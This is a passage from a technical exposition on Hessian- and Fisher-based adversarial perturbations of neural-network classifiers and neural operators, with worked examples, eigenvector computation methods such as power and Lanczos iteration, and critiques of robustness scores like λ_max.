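Its derivative with respect to zₖ is pₖ − yₖ, and its matrix of second derivatives with respect to the logits is diag(p) − ppᵀ. The chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the input, g = Jᵀ(p − y). Both J and p depend on x, so differentiating again produces two terms:

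H = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J + Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)∇²zₖ.

The first term is the Fisher matrix F, also known as the Gauss–Newton matrix. It comes from the curvature of softmax and the logarithm, and it does not depend on the label. It also has no negative eigenvalues. To see why, let aₖ be the first-order change that δ causes in logit k, which is entry k of Jδ. Then

δᵀFδ = Σₖ pₖaₖ² − (Σₖ pₖaₖ)²,

which is the variance of the changes aₖ when class k has probability pₖ. A variance cannot be negative.

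The second term comes from the curvature of the network itself and can have eigenvalues of either sign. In least-squares problems it is common to drop the corresponding term when the errors are small, because JᵀJ keeps its size as the errors shrink. That argument fails for cross-entropy. With two classes, class 1 correct and s = z₁ − z₂, the Hessian is

H = p₂(p₁∇s∇sᵀ − ∇²s).

As the network becomes more confident in the right answer, p₂ shrinks both parts by the same factor. If the network is confidently wrong, p₁ is close to 0, so the first part nearly vanishes, leaving mostly the second.

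The small classifier from the first section shows how much this can matter. Subtracting 15(0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 0.2)² from its score for class 1 leaves the prediction, g and F unchanged at x = (0.4, 0.2), because the term and its gradient are both zero there. The largest eigenvalue of F is still 2.62, in the direction (0.6, 0.8). But H gains an eigenvalue of 0.119 × 30 = 3.58 in the direction (0.8, −0.6), so its leading eigenvector turns by 90°. Adding the term instead gives H an eigenvalue of −3.58 in that direction.

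### ReLU networks have only the Fisher part

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so ∇²zₖ = 0 everywhere except on the borders between pieces, which have no volume. Away from those borders, the second term vanishes and H = F. *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2018) uses this to prove that the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue at almost every input. The proof covers networks of convolutional and fully connected layers with ReLU activations, with or without batch normalisation. Softplus activations, attention and layer normalisation are not piecewise linear, so the second term remains in networks that contain them.

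Yao and colleagues warn that the result does not make the loss convex in x, because the gradient can jump at a border. Such a kink can also hide the entire effect of a perturbation from g, H and F. In a two-class network with a single input and s = 2 − 3 max(x, 0), the logits are constant around x = −0.01, so g, H and F are all zero there. Yet δ = 0.1 moves the input past the kink, which reduces s from 2 to 1.73 and raises the loss from 0.127 to 0.163. Two correct programs can also return different values of H at this input, because automatic differentiation gives zero curvature, while a finite-difference estimate whose step crosses the kink does not.

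The choice of loss matters as much as the choice of activation. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, attacked the difference between the best wrong logit and the correct one because this lowered accuracy more than attacking cross-entropy did. In a ReLU network, the Hessian of this difference is zero almost everywhere, so its eigenvectors can't be used to choose an attack direction. The gradient attack is exactly optimal as long as the ball stays inside one linear piece and the same wrong class has the highest wrong logit throughout. Qin and colleagues used softplus networks because their training method requires a smooth loss, and in those networks the difference does have curvature.

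### The Fisher matrix from the KL divergence

The KL divergence D(δ) between the predictions before and after a perturbation splits into two sums:

D(δ) = −Σₖ pₖ(x) ln pₖ(x + δ) + Σₖ pₖ(x) ln pₖ(x).

The second sum does not depend on δ. The first is cross-entropy with the fixed probabilities p(x) in place of the label y, so the formulas for g and H apply with y = p(x). At δ = 0 the error p − y is then exactly zero. This removes the gradient and the curvature term together and leaves

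D(δ) ≈ ½δᵀFδ.

The Fisher matrix F is the exact Hessian of the KL divergence at δ = 0 for any twice-differentiable network, but it equals the Hessian of the labelled loss only where the logits have zero second derivatives with respect to the input.

There is a second way to write F. Wei and colleagues derive the gradient of a log-probability,

∇ln pₖ = ∇zₖ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇zⱼ,

which is the gradient of logit k minus the average gradient, weighted by probability. The Fisher matrix is then

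F = Σₖ pₖ (∇ln pₖ)(∇ln pₖ)ᵀ.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, interpret this as a variance, where F measures how far the gradients of the different logits spread around their average. Zhao and colleagues use a third form, with the Jacobian of the probabilities instead of the logits and diag(1/p) as the weighting matrix. All three forms give the same F, but combining diag(1/p) with the Jacobian of the logits gives a different matrix, because each weighting matrix is specific to its Jacobian.

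Leaving out the weights can also mislead. Adding the same function of x to every logit leaves the probabilities, and therefore F, unchanged, but it can change JᵀJ. Suppose both scores of the small classifier increase by 10(0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂). The rows of J become (11, −2) and (8, −6), and the leading eigenvector of JᵀJ becomes (0.93, −0.37), which is 75° from the only direction that affects the prediction. A perturbation of length 0.1 along this eigenvector changes s by 0.13, compared with 0.5 along the leading eigenvector of F.

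The KL divergence measures change in the prediction, which is harmful only if the prediction was right. If the network has already misclassified the input, changing the prediction may correct the error. Miyato and colleagues use the prediction in place of the label because the two should be close when the network has been trained on many labelled examples. An attacker who knows the label can avoid the problem by using H, or by using F and keeping g.

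### At most K − 1 directions matter

The second form of F also limits its rank, the number of nonzero eigenvalues. F is built from K vectors ∇ln pₖ, and these satisfy

Σₖ pₖ∇ln pₖ = Σₖ ∇pₖ = 0,

because the probabilities always sum to 1. One of the vectors is therefore a combination of the others, and F has rank at most K − 1. Yao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues state the weaker limit K. Sengupta and Anastasio (2026), in *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers*, give K − 1.

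The same dependence affects a theorem of Zhao and colleagues on the optimality of their attack. The theorem assumes that JJᵀ is invertible, where J is the Jacobian of the probabilities, but it can't be because the rows of J sum to zero. The theorem would have to be restated for K − 1 of the probabilities.

Because F has low rank, a perturbation along v₁ is guaranteed to have a larger effect than random noise has on average, within the quadratic model. For random noise of length ε, the mean of δᵀFδ is ε² times the average eigenvalue. A CIFAR-10 classifier has 3,072 inputs and ten classes, so at most 9 eigenvalues are nonzero. If their sum is T, the average eigenvalue is T/3,072 and the largest is at least T/9. A perturbation along v₁ therefore increases the KL divergence at least 3,072/9 ≈ 341 times as much as random noise of the same length does on average. The noise would have to be at least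 18 times as long to match it. With 150,528 inputs and 1,000 classes, the increase in KL divergence is at least 150 times as large as for random noise of the same length.

Sengupta and Anastasio apply the idea to retinal scans of 256 × 256 pixels that a network sorts into three classes, one healthy and two diseased. At most two of the 65,536 eigenvalues are nonzero. They split each image into a component along the leading eigenvectors and a remainder. Across several medical tasks, they found that perturbing the leading component affected confidence and accuracy more than perturbing the remainder. They caution that the effects of finite perturbations may not follow the order of the eigenvalues, because those effects depend on the perturbation's sign, on how close the other classes are and on curvature beyond the quadratic model.

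In a ReLU network, the low rank of F reduces the attack problem to at most K − 1 dimensions. The loss gradient is −∇ln p for the correct class, which is one of the vectors from which F is built, so the gradient attack, the eigenvector attack and the exact trust-region solution all lie in the same low-dimensional space. For ten classes, the exact solution requires a 9 × 9 matrix instead of a 3,072 × 3,072 one.

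It also means that H has no inverse, which is a problem for attacks based on Newton's method. Yao and colleagues tested a perturbation in the direction H⁻¹g, computed approximately with an iterative solver. It reduced an ordinary network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 22.9%, whereas the gradient attack reduced it to 12.4%. They attribute the weaker result to numerical problems caused by the low rank, and to the difference between increasing the loss and moving towards the nearest decision boundary. Another possible reason is that H⁻¹g divides each component of the gradient by its eigenvalue λᵢ, which shrinks the component along v₁ the most. The optimal perturbation divides by μ − λᵢ instead, which favours that component.

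### With two classes, the eigenvector is the gradient

For two classes, Sengupta and Anastasio give the Fisher matrix as

F = p₁p₂∇s∇sᵀ.

In a two-class network, the Fisher matrix has one nonzero eigenvalue, p₁p₂‖∇s‖², where s is the difference between the two logits, and its eigenvector v₁ points along ∇s. If class 1 is correct, the gradient of the loss is −p₂∇s, which lies on the same line. The Fisher eigenvector attack and the gradient attack are therefore the same perturbation once the attacker has chosen the sign that raises the loss. If one beats the other in a single step of equal length, the cause must be the sign, the numerical accuracy or some other detail of the implementation. Only the loss Hessian H can give a different direction, through the term −p₂∇²s in a smooth network.

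With three classes, the two attacks can point in different directions. Suppose that class 1 is correct and its logit is constant. The logit of class 2 rises with slope 1 along the first input, and the logit of class 3 rises with slope 5 along the second. At the current input, the probabilities are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Each component of the gradient is a wrong class's probability times its slope, so g = (0.09, 0.05). Each diagonal entry of F is roughly a wrong class's probability times the square of its slope, which is about 0.08 for class 2 and 0.25 for class 3. The top eigenvector v₁ therefore points within 2° of the second input, at 63° to the gradient.

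At ε = 0.1 the gradient attack raises the true loss by 0.0109 and the eigenvector attack by 0.0062. At ε = 1 the increases are 0.21 and 0.90, and only the eigenvector attack changes the predicted class. The boundary with class 3 is 0.9 away and v₁ points almost straight at it, while the gradient attack crosses it only at a length of 1.85.

However, F does not directly encode where the boundaries lie. If the slope of class 3 is 2 instead of 5, v₁ turns towards the boundary with class 2, at a distance of 2.30, even though the boundary with class 3 is closer, at 2.25.

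### Regression and the Jacobian

For squared error, the full quadratic model has the matrix 2JᵀJ + 2Σₖ(fₖ − yₖ)∇²fₖ. Balda and colleagues linearise the network, which removes the second term, and then assume y ≈ f(x), which removes the gradient. They assume this because the attacker often does not know y, as with a network that colours grey photographs whose true colours may never have been recorded. An autoencoder is an exception because it is trained to reconstruct its input, so the correct output is known.

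This leaves the eigenvalue problem of the first section. Its maximum is ε²σ_max², attained at δ = ±εv₁, where v₁ is the leading eigenvector of JᵀJ and σ_max² is the largest eigenvalue.

If the error is r = f(x) − y, the gradient term can contribute up to 2ε‖r‖σ_max, compared with ε²σ_max² from the quadratic term. Ignoring the gradient is therefore safe when 2‖r‖ is much smaller than εσ_max, the output change that the attack causes. A network that is accurate by everyday standards can fail this condition when ε is small. In the two-output example of the first section, an error of 0.1 made the eigenvector attack the weaker of the two attacks at ε = 0.01.

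Balda and colleagues describe the version with the gradient term as NP-hard in general, which is true when the budget can use any norm. Under an L2 budget, it is a trust-region problem with an exact solution, so an attacker who knows y does not need to drop the gradient term.

JᵀJ is also a Fisher matrix, up to a constant factor, when the network's output is a normal distribution with constant variance, which Miyato and colleagues suggest using for regression. If the distribution has mean f(x) and variance τ² in each output, the KL divergence between the predictions before and after the perturbation is ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖²/(2τ²). Its Hessian at δ = 0 is JᵀJ/τ².

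### Other budgets

The worst-case perturbation is an eigenvector only because the budget limits its Euclidean length. For example, we can maximise ‖Jδ‖² under three different caps of the same size for a two-input, two-output network whose Jacobian J has rows (2, 1) and (0, 1).

| Budget | Best perturbation | ‖Jδ‖² |
|---|---|---|
| L1: absolute changes sum to at most ε | ±ε(1, 0) | 4ε² |
| L2: Euclidean length at most ε | ±ε(0.85, 0.53) | 5.24ε² |
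| L∞: each change at most ε | ±ε(1, 1) | 10ε² |

The gains cannot be used to rank the budgets, because the L∞ budget permits longer perturbations. The budgets differ in the shape of the solution and the difficulty of finding it. A convex function such as ‖Jδ‖² reaches its maximum at a corner of the permitted region. The L1 region has 2n corners, each of which puts the whole budget on one input. So the attacker computes the length of every column of J and changes the input with the longest column. In a greyscale image, that input is a single pixel.

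The L∞ region has 2ⁿ corners, one for every pattern of signs, and finding the best of them is NP-hard. Balda and colleagues relate it to MaxCut, the problem of dividing the nodes of a network into two groups so that the links between the groups have the greatest total weight. A standard approximation by semidefinite programming takes time proportional to about n⁶. They instead use a faster greedy rule, which has no guarantee of how close it comes to the best corner. The rule sorts the inputs by column length, gives the first a plus sign, and gives each later input the sign that adds to the output change accumulated so far.

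When the loss is linear, the sign of the gradient solves the L∞ problem, which is then as easy as the L2 problem. With a quadratic objective, only the L2 problem has an efficient exact solution for every matrix.

### When the gradient predicts attacks better than σ_max

Sun's *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025, revised 2026) provides a direct test of the assumption that the error is negligible. A neural operator is a network that replaces a slow numerical solver for a physical equation. It takes a function, such as the initial state of a fluid, and predicts the solution. Perturbing the input also changes the correct solution, so Sun reruns the solver at the perturbed input and attacks the difference e between the network's output and the solver's. The loss is ½‖e‖², and J_e is the Jacobian of e.

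Sun compared the increase in this loss under PGD attacks with three quantities computed at the unperturbed input: the gradient length ‖J_eᵀe‖, the largest singular value of J_e and the largest singular value of the network's own Jacobian. The table gives their correlations with the increase. Burgers' equation describes a simple one-dimensional flow, and the Navier–Stokes equations here describe a two-dimensional flow.

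| Equation and budget | Gradient length | σ_max of J_e | σ_max of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers, ε = 0.005 | 0.997 | 0.963 | −0.266 |
| Burgers, ε = 0.08 | 0.892 | 0.842 | −0.111 |
| Burgers, ε = 0.4 | 0.601 | 0.587 | 0.016 |
| Navier–Stokes, ε = 8 | 0.900 | 0.838 | 0.687 |
| Navier–Stokes, ε = 32 | 0.714 | 0.749 | 0.797 |
| Navier–Stokes, ε = 64 | 0.627 | 0.695 | 0.800 |

The Burgers rows pool 150 measurements from six trained networks and use logarithms. The Navier–Stokes rows use raw values for 20 inputs to one network, so small differences between their columns mean little.

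The gradient is the better predictor at small budgets, as theory requires when e is not zero, and its lead over σ_max narrows or disappears as the budget grows. For Burgers' equation, the attack also aligned more closely with the gradient (average absolute cosine 0.76) than with the leading eigenvector of J_eᵀJ_e (0.25). With 1,024 inputs, two random directions would have an average absolute cosine of about 0.02, so the eigenvector still gave some information about the attack's direction.

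The weak results for the network's own Jacobian on Burgers' equation have a different cause. In a separate check on five inputs, the leading eigenvectors of the network and the solver were almost parallel, with a similarity of 0.996. A perturbation in that direction moves both outputs together, so their difference barely changes. The leading direction of J_e had a similarity of only 0.22 with the network's. An attacker must therefore differentiate the quantity that the loss depends on, which the network's Jacobian alone does not capture when the correct answer changes with the input.

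σ_max can even rank networks in the wrong order. On a third problem, flow through a porous material, Sun compared seven ways of training. The network with the smallest increase in loss under attack, 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ compared with 9.7 × 10⁻⁶ for the baseline, had the largest σ_max of all seven, almost double the baseline's. That attack flips entries of a two-valued input instead of using an L2 budget, which makes it weaker evidence about eigenvectors but a fair warning about using σ_max as a score.

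### λ_max depends on the scale of the outputs

Scores based on the Fisher matrix have a further weakness. Consider a two-class network with linear logits, s = 2.2 and ‖∇s‖ = 2. The decision boundary is 2.2/2 = 1.1 away. The probabilities are 0.900 and 0.100, so

λ_max = p₁p₂‖∇s‖² = 0.0898 × 4 = 0.36.

Multiplying both logits by ten doesn't change the network's decision at any input, so the shortest perturbation that changes the class still has length 22/20 = 1.1. But p₂ falls to 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, so λ_max falls by a factor of more than three million, to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, even though ‖∇s‖² rises to 400. Dividing the original logits by ten also lowers λ_max, to 0.0099.

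The quadratic model fails along with the eigenvalue. A perturbation of length 1.2 towards the boundary changes the class in both networks. The model predicts a KL divergence of 0.26 for the original network, where the true value is 0.45, and 8 × 10⁻⁸ for the rescaled one, where the true value is 2.1. In the rescaled network, softmax is so flat near the input that its second derivative there does not reflect the steep part closer to the boundary. In single precision, p₁ rounds to exactly 1 and part of the gradient disappears.

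Zhang and colleagues interpret a small λ_max at a confident input as a sign of a stable, robust region, and they propose the average of 1/λ_max over a dataset as a measure of robustness. The example contradicts that interpretation, because rescaling raises confidence without moving the boundary. Averaging reciprocals makes the problem worse, because a few very confident inputs can determine the result for a whole dataset. On this input, the original network would score 2.8 and the rescaled one about nine million. Zhang and colleagues do report a strong correlation between their measure and vulnerability to attack across several architectures. Such a correlation can hold among similarly trained networks, where confidence and distance to the boundary may rise together, but it cannot support a comparison between networks whose logits have different scales.

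With more than two classes, the scale of the logits also affects v₁. In the three-class example above, v₁ points towards class 3, which has the nearest boundary. Doubling all the logits leaves the boundaries in place but turns v₁ by almost 90°, towards class 2, because the probability of class 3 falls much faster than that of class 2. The gradient of the cross-entropy also turns towards class 2. The gradient of the difference between any two logits doubles in length but keeps its direction, which is a good reason to attack each wrong class separately, as Qin and colleagues did in their strongest test.

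A 2018 experiment by Yao and colleagues shows that λ_max can fail in ordinary networks. They trained the same CIFAR-10 architecture with different batch sizes (the number of images per training step). They then measured the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, the gradient length, and the accuracy under a fast gradient sign attack that changed each input value by at most 0.02.

| Batch size | λ_max, test images | Gradient length | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
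|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 234.5 | 23.6 | 76.8% | 31.2% |
| 512 | 100.0 | 10.4 | 79.3% | 12.9% |

The network with less than half the curvature and less than half the gradient was much easier to attack. Yao and colleagues suggest that large batches produce less stable decision boundaries. A difference in logit scale could also contribute, and their measurements do not distinguish between the two explanations.

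The ratio s/‖∇s‖ is safer than λ_max for comparing networks, because rescaling multiplies s and ‖∇s‖ by the same factor. In the example, the ratio is 1.1 at both scales. It is the exact distance to the boundary only when the logits are linear. In a deep network, it is a first-order estimate that needs to be checked with an actual attack.

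## Computing the leading eigenvector in a large network

The eigenvector attack needs v₁, the leading eigenvector of H, F or JᵀJ. A standard eigenvalue routine takes the whole n × n matrix as input and does work proportional to n³. In 2018, Zhao and colleagues reported that such a routine took 1.49 seconds for one CIFAR-10 image. They listed the same calculation as intractable for ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

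An attacker can find v₁ without forming the chosen matrix M. The methods below need only products Mv, where v is any vector of length n, and each product takes a few passes through the network.

### Four ways to multiply

The most general way to compute Hv is double backpropagation. A program computes the gradient g, takes its inner product with v, and differentiates the result with respect to the input. With v held fixed, this gives Hv. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (Singla, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1994 result by Pearlmutter that this takes about as long as computing the gradient.

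Double backpropagation gives Hv, including the curvature of the logits, when applied to the labelled loss. It gives Fv when applied to the KL divergence at δ = 0, but the program must then treat the original prediction p(x) as a constant. If both predictions vary with the input, the divergence is zero everywhere, so every product is zero too.

For JᵀJ, a forward pass turns v into the output change Jv, and a backward pass multiplies the result by Jᵀ. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, compute singular vectors of J this way. The Fisher matrix needs one extra step between the two passes. With a = Jv, set

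wₖ = pₖ(aₖ − Σⱼ pⱼaⱼ),

and then Fv = Jᵀw. The number of passes does not depend on the number of classes.

Zhao and colleagues instead sum over the classes:

Fv = Σₖ pₖ(gₖᵀv)gₖ,

where gₖ is the gradient of −ln pₖ. This takes K backward passes, one per class. The gradients do not depend on v, so a program can store them and reuse them for every later product. For 1,000 classes and 150,528 inputs they fill about 0.6 gigabytes in single precision.

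The last method is a finite difference. The gradient of the KL divergence D is zero at δ = 0, so Miyato and colleagues approximate the product from one gradient at a nearby point:

Fd ≈ ∇D(ξd)/ξ,

where d is a unit vector and ξ a small step. They set ξ = 10⁻⁶ in all their experiments, and *Geometry-Aware Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot Automatic Modulation Recognition* still used that value in 2026.

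Such a small step is risky in single precision. On a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values between 0 and 1, a random step of length 10⁻⁶ changes a typical value by 1.8 × 10⁻⁸. Single-precision numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so adding the step to a bright pixel usually leaves it unchanged. The method can still work because ∇D(ξd) equals Jᵀ(p(x + ξd) − p(x)). Rounding errors corrupt the difference in brackets, but the result is still a combination of the K rows of J. An attacker can compute the eigenvector accurately with double precision, a larger step such as 10⁻³, or double backpropagation, which needs no step.

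With the labelled loss, the gradient g at δ = 0 is not zero, so the program has to subtract it when approximating the Hessian-vector product: Hd ≈ [∇ℓ(x + ξd) − g]/ξ. When ξ = 10⁻⁶, a relative rounding error of 10⁻⁷ in g becomes an error of 0.1‖g‖ in Hd.

### Power iteration

The simplest algorithm that uses these products has three steps:

1. Draw a random vector and scale it to length 1. Call it d.
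2. Compute Md.
3. Scale Md to length 1, make it the new d, and go back to step 2.

Power iteration works because each multiplication by M scales the component along eigenvector vᵢ by its eigenvalue λᵢ. If the starting vector is Σcᵢvᵢ, the coefficients after k iterations are in the proportions cᵢλᵢᵏ. If λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue in absolute value, the component along v₁ outgrows all the others, and the component along v₂ shrinks relative to it by a factor of |λ₂/λ₁| per iteration. The Rayleigh quotient dᵀMd estimates λ₁, and its error shrinks by the square of that factor.

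For the matrix diag(4, 1) and a start along (1, 1), the factor is 1/4. The last column of the table gives the residual ‖Md − λd‖, where λ is the Rayleigh quotient.

| Iterations | Direction of d | Angle to v₁ | Rayleigh quotient | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 45° | 2.5 | 1.50 |
| 1 | (4, 1) | 14.0° | 3.82 | 0.71 |
| 2 | (16, 1) | 3.6° | 3.99 | 0.19 |
| 3 | (64, 1) | 0.9° | 3.999 | 0.05 |

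Convergence is slow when the two largest eigenvalues are close. With λ₂/λ₁ = 0.99, it takes about 229 iterations to reduce the relative size of the component along the second eigenvector tenfold. Since eigenvectors with nearly equal eigenvalues give nearly equal gains, an attacker can stop once the Rayleigh quotient levels off, even if the direction of d is still changing.

### Negative eigenvalues

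Power iteration finds the eigenvalue that is largest in absolute value, which need not be λ_max. For diag(4, −5), it converges to (0, 1). A step of length ε in that direction lowers the quadratic model by 2.5ε², whereas a step along (1, 0) would raise it by 2ε². The failure is visible in the Rayleigh quotient, which starts at −0.5 for (1, 1), then falls to −1.49, −2.38 and on towards −5. For diag(4, −4), the iteration from the same start alternates between (1, 1) and (1, −1) and never converges.

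F and JᵀJ have no negative eigenvalues, and neither does the loss Hessian of a ReLU network away from its kinks. The problem of negative eigenvalues arises with the loss Hessian of smooth networks.

Replacing M with M + cI fixes this problem. The shift adds c to every eigenvalue, leaves the eigenvectors unchanged, and requires only one extra vector addition per product. If a first run ends at a negative eigenvalue, that eigenvalue is λ_min, and setting c = −λ_min makes all the shifted eigenvalues nonnegative. For diag(4, −5), c = 5 gives diag(9, 0), and a single iteration then gives v₁ exactly. Too large a shift slows convergence because it brings the ratio of the eigenvalues close to 1. With c = 100, the eigenvalues are 104 and 95, and each iteration removes only about 9% of the unwanted component.

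### Gradient ascent as power iteration

Projected gradient ascent on ½δᵀMδ performs almost the same calculation. The gradient at δ is Mδ, so a step of size α followed by rescaling to length ε gives

δ ← ε(δ + αMδ)/‖δ + αMδ‖.

This is power iteration on I + αM or, equivalently, on M + (1/α)I. Including the previous δ in the update shifts M by 1/α. As α grows, this shift approaches zero and the method approaches ordinary power iteration on M. For diag(4, 1), each step multiplies the unwanted component, relative to the leading one, by 0.79 when α = 0.1, by 0.4 when α = 1 and by 0.25 in the limit of large α.

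The step size that gives the fastest convergence is not always the safest. For diag(4, −5), gradient ascent converges to v₁ for every step size α below 2, because the shift is then large enough. At larger step sizes, it fails in the same way as power iteration.

Roth and colleagues prove the large-step limit for attacks on actual networks. Their theorem applies to ReLU networks when the attack maximises the distance between the logits of the original and perturbed inputs and the whole ball lies inside one linear piece. They argue that the equivalence also holds approximately in larger balls, as long as the Jacobian stays nearly constant.

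Each iteration of Miyato and colleagues' finite-difference method moves to ξd, computes the gradient of the KL divergence D there and rescales it. Setting ξ = ε turns this into PGD on D with an unlimited step size. PGD therefore depends on the loss at distance ε from the input, while the finite-difference method with a small ξ finds an eigenvector of the Hessian of D at the input.

With a label, the update also includes the gradient g, and its large-step limit becomes δ ← ε(g + Hδ)/‖g + Hδ‖. This is the fixed-point iteration from the first section, which is meant to find the solution of the trust-region problem rather than v₁.

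### Lanczos iteration

Lanczos iteration stores the earlier vectors that power iteration discards and finds the combination of them with the largest Rayleigh quotient. At each step, it multiplies the newest vector by M, subtracts the components along the stored vectors and rescales the remainder. After k products, the stored vectors are perpendicular unit vectors that form the columns of an n × k matrix Q. The program then computes the leading eigenvector y of the small matrix QᵀMQ and estimates v₁ as Qy.

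Lanczos iteration chooses the best combination from a set that includes power iteration's answer, so in exact arithmetic it never does worse from the same start with the same number of products. It does far better when power iteration converges slowly. If λ₂/λ₁ = 0.99 and the remaining eigenvalues lie between 0 and λ₂, the standard convergence bound gives about 12 products for a tenfold reduction of the error, compared with 229 for power iteration. Lanczos iteration also needs no shift, because it maximizes the Rayleigh quotient rather than the absolute value.

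Lanczos iteration has to store k vectors, and rounding errors gradually make them less orthogonal unless the program repeats the subtractions that keep them orthogonal. It also yields estimates of several top eigenvectors at once. To get all the singular values, Roth and colleagues extracted the Jacobian as an explicit matrix and decomposed it.

### An exact shortcut through a K × K matrix

For the Fisher matrix of a classifier with a moderate number of classes, no iteration over the network is needed. Wei and colleagues (2026) write F = AAᵀ, where A is the n × K matrix with columns √pₖ∇ln pₖ. They then form the K × K matrix B = AᵀA. If u is an eigenvector of B with a nonzero eigenvalue λ, then

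F(Au) = A(AᵀAu) = A(λu) = λ(Au),

so Au is an eigenvector of F with the same eigenvalue. Its length is √λ for a unit vector u, so dividing by √λ gives v₁ when λ is the largest eigenvalue.

The small classifier has p = (0.881, 0.119) and weight vector (3, 4). The columns of A are 0.112 × (3, 4) and −0.304 × (3, 4), so

B = [[0.313, −0.850], [−0.850, 2.312]].

The largest eigenvalue of B is 2.62, with eigenvector u = (0.345, −0.939). Multiplying u by A gives 0.324 × (3, 4), which has length 1.62 = √2.62 and points along (0.6, 0.8), as it should. The other eigenvalue is 0. For every classifier, (√p₁, …, √p_K) is an eigenvector of B with eigenvalue 0, because the probability-weighted gradients sum to zero. Checking that B times this vector is zero is therefore a quick test for programming errors.

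Wei and colleagues give the complexity as O(nK² + K³) in time and O(nK) in memory, compared with O(Kn² + n³) and O(n²) for the direct method. For CIFAR-10, nK² + K³ is about 310,000 and n³ is about 29 billion. These counts exclude the K backward passes that produce the gradients, which are likely to take up most of the running time in a deep network.

Singla and colleagues used an equivalent decomposition for ReLU networks in 2019. They factorised diag(p) − ppᵀ, the K × K matrix in the middle of F, instead of weighting the gradients. The full calculation for an ImageNet image took about 4.2 seconds with ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, on one graphics card of the time.

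The shortcut applies to F but not to the loss Hessian of a smooth network, whose curvature term does not factorise this way. A also grows with the number of classes. With 150,528 inputs and 50,000 classes, it would fill 30 gigabytes, so the forward-then-backward product is the better choice in that case.

Wei and colleagues suspect that having 200 classes increases the variance of the estimated Fisher matrix, making its leading eigenvector less accurate. However, summing over all the classes involves no sampling, so the matrix is exact up to rounding for a given network and input. Their other suggestions, an underfitted network and the limits of a single step, are more plausible. Their training algorithm also uses only the signs of the entries of v₁, with a cap on each value, so its step is not the L2 solution.

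### Timings and sampled classes

Zhao and colleagues timed several methods in 2018, using a shortened version of the VGG network for CIFAR-10 and the 152-layer ResNet-152 for ImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10, seconds | ImageNet, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Full eigendecomposition | 1.49 | intractable |
| Lanczos iteration | 0.30 | 58.63 |
| Power iteration | 0.28 | 47.79 |
| Lanczos iteration, sampled classes | 0.15 | 7.23 |
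| Power iteration, sampled classes | 0.25 | 3.15 |

Without sampling, Lanczos iteration was slightly slower than power iteration despite its better convergence, probably because both needed so few products that Lanczos could save hardly any. The unsampled ImageNet times are also more than ten times the 4.2 seconds that Singla and colleagues needed for an exact answer. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that iterating over all 1,000 classes was inefficient even then.

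Zhao and colleagues drew classes at random with probabilities pₖ and averaged (gₖᵀv)gₖ over the draws, using about a fifth as many draws as there were classes. This alone would suggest a fivefold speedup, but power iteration became 15 times faster on ImageNet. When a network is confident, most draws return the same class, so the roughly 200 draws may involve far fewer than 200 different gradients.

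They found that sampling did not make the attack less effective. Sampling can fail, though, when an improbable class has a steep gradient. In the three-class example of the previous section, class 3 has a probability of only 0.01 but determines v₁. Ten draws miss it 90% of the time, and the estimated eigenvector is then at least 60° from the true one.

### When one iteration is enough

Miyato and colleagues used a single power iteration, which seems too few because a random starting vector in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to v₁. *Geometry-Aware Contrastive Learning* calculates that in 256 dimensions, at most about 1.2% of random vectors have a cosine of 0.2 or more with a given direction.

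One iteration can be enough because F has low rank. At most K − 1 of its eigenvalues are nonzero, so the first product with F removes the starting vector's components along all the other eigenvectors. Suppose the only nonzero eigenvalues are 4 and 1. A random start typically has components of similar size along v₁ and v₂, so one iteration leaves d at a median angle of 14° to v₁, whatever the number of inputs. If the other 3,071 eigenvalues of a CIFAR-10 problem were all 1, one iteration from a start with equal components would raise the Rayleigh quotient to only 1.02, and reaching 3.87 would take four. Power iteration can be similarly slow on the loss Hessian of a smooth network, because the Hessian's curvature term can have full rank.

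Low rank alone does not guarantee that a few iterations bring d close to v₁. In the example with eigenvalues 4 and 1, d is still more than 45° from v₁ for 16% of starts after one iteration, 4% after two and 1% after three. Convergence is also slower when more classes have similar eigenvalues. With one eigenvalue of 4 and eight of 2, a start with equal components along all nine eigenvectors gives Rayleigh quotients of 2.67, 3.33 and 3.78 after one, two and three iterations.

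Miyato and colleagues' experiments support using a single iteration for their purpose. The KL divergence rose clearly from zero iterations to one and then levelled off, and the trained networks' test error stayed near 14.2% with one, two or four iterations. They concluded that λ₁/λ₂ was very large in their networks, but warned that this might not be true of others. Test error is also a very indirect measure of an eigenvector's accuracy.

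Singla and colleagues identify a case in which the ratio must be large. They prove that the Hessian of a ReLU network approaches rank one as the number of classes grows, if the network assigns almost all the probability to one class and spreads the rest evenly over the others. The leading eigenvector is then parallel to the gradient. One iteration is enough, but hardly worth doing, because the gradient attack gives the same perturbation. They also compared explanations of the network's predictions computed with and without the Hessian on 1,000 ImageNet images. The explanations nearly agreed when the network's confidence was high and differed when it was low.

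Unlike Miyato and colleagues, Roth and colleagues state that one iteration does not in general approximate the dominant singular vector well enough. However, Roth and colleagues use the Jacobian without class probabilities, whereas Miyato and colleagues use F, which gives little weight to most improbable classes. This weighting tends to make the largest eigenvalue of F stand out more. A practical way to test whether one iteration is enough for a new network is to run a second and third on a few inputs and see how much the Rayleigh quotient rises.

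### Checking convergence and choosing the sign

The residual ‖Mv − λv‖, with v of length 1 and λ = vᵀMv, measures how far v is from being an eigenvector. If M is symmetric and the residual is r, then M has an eigenvalue within r of λ. Computing the residual needs no extra matrix-vector product, since power iteration already computes Mv. If the products come from finite differences, their error limits how small the residual can become.

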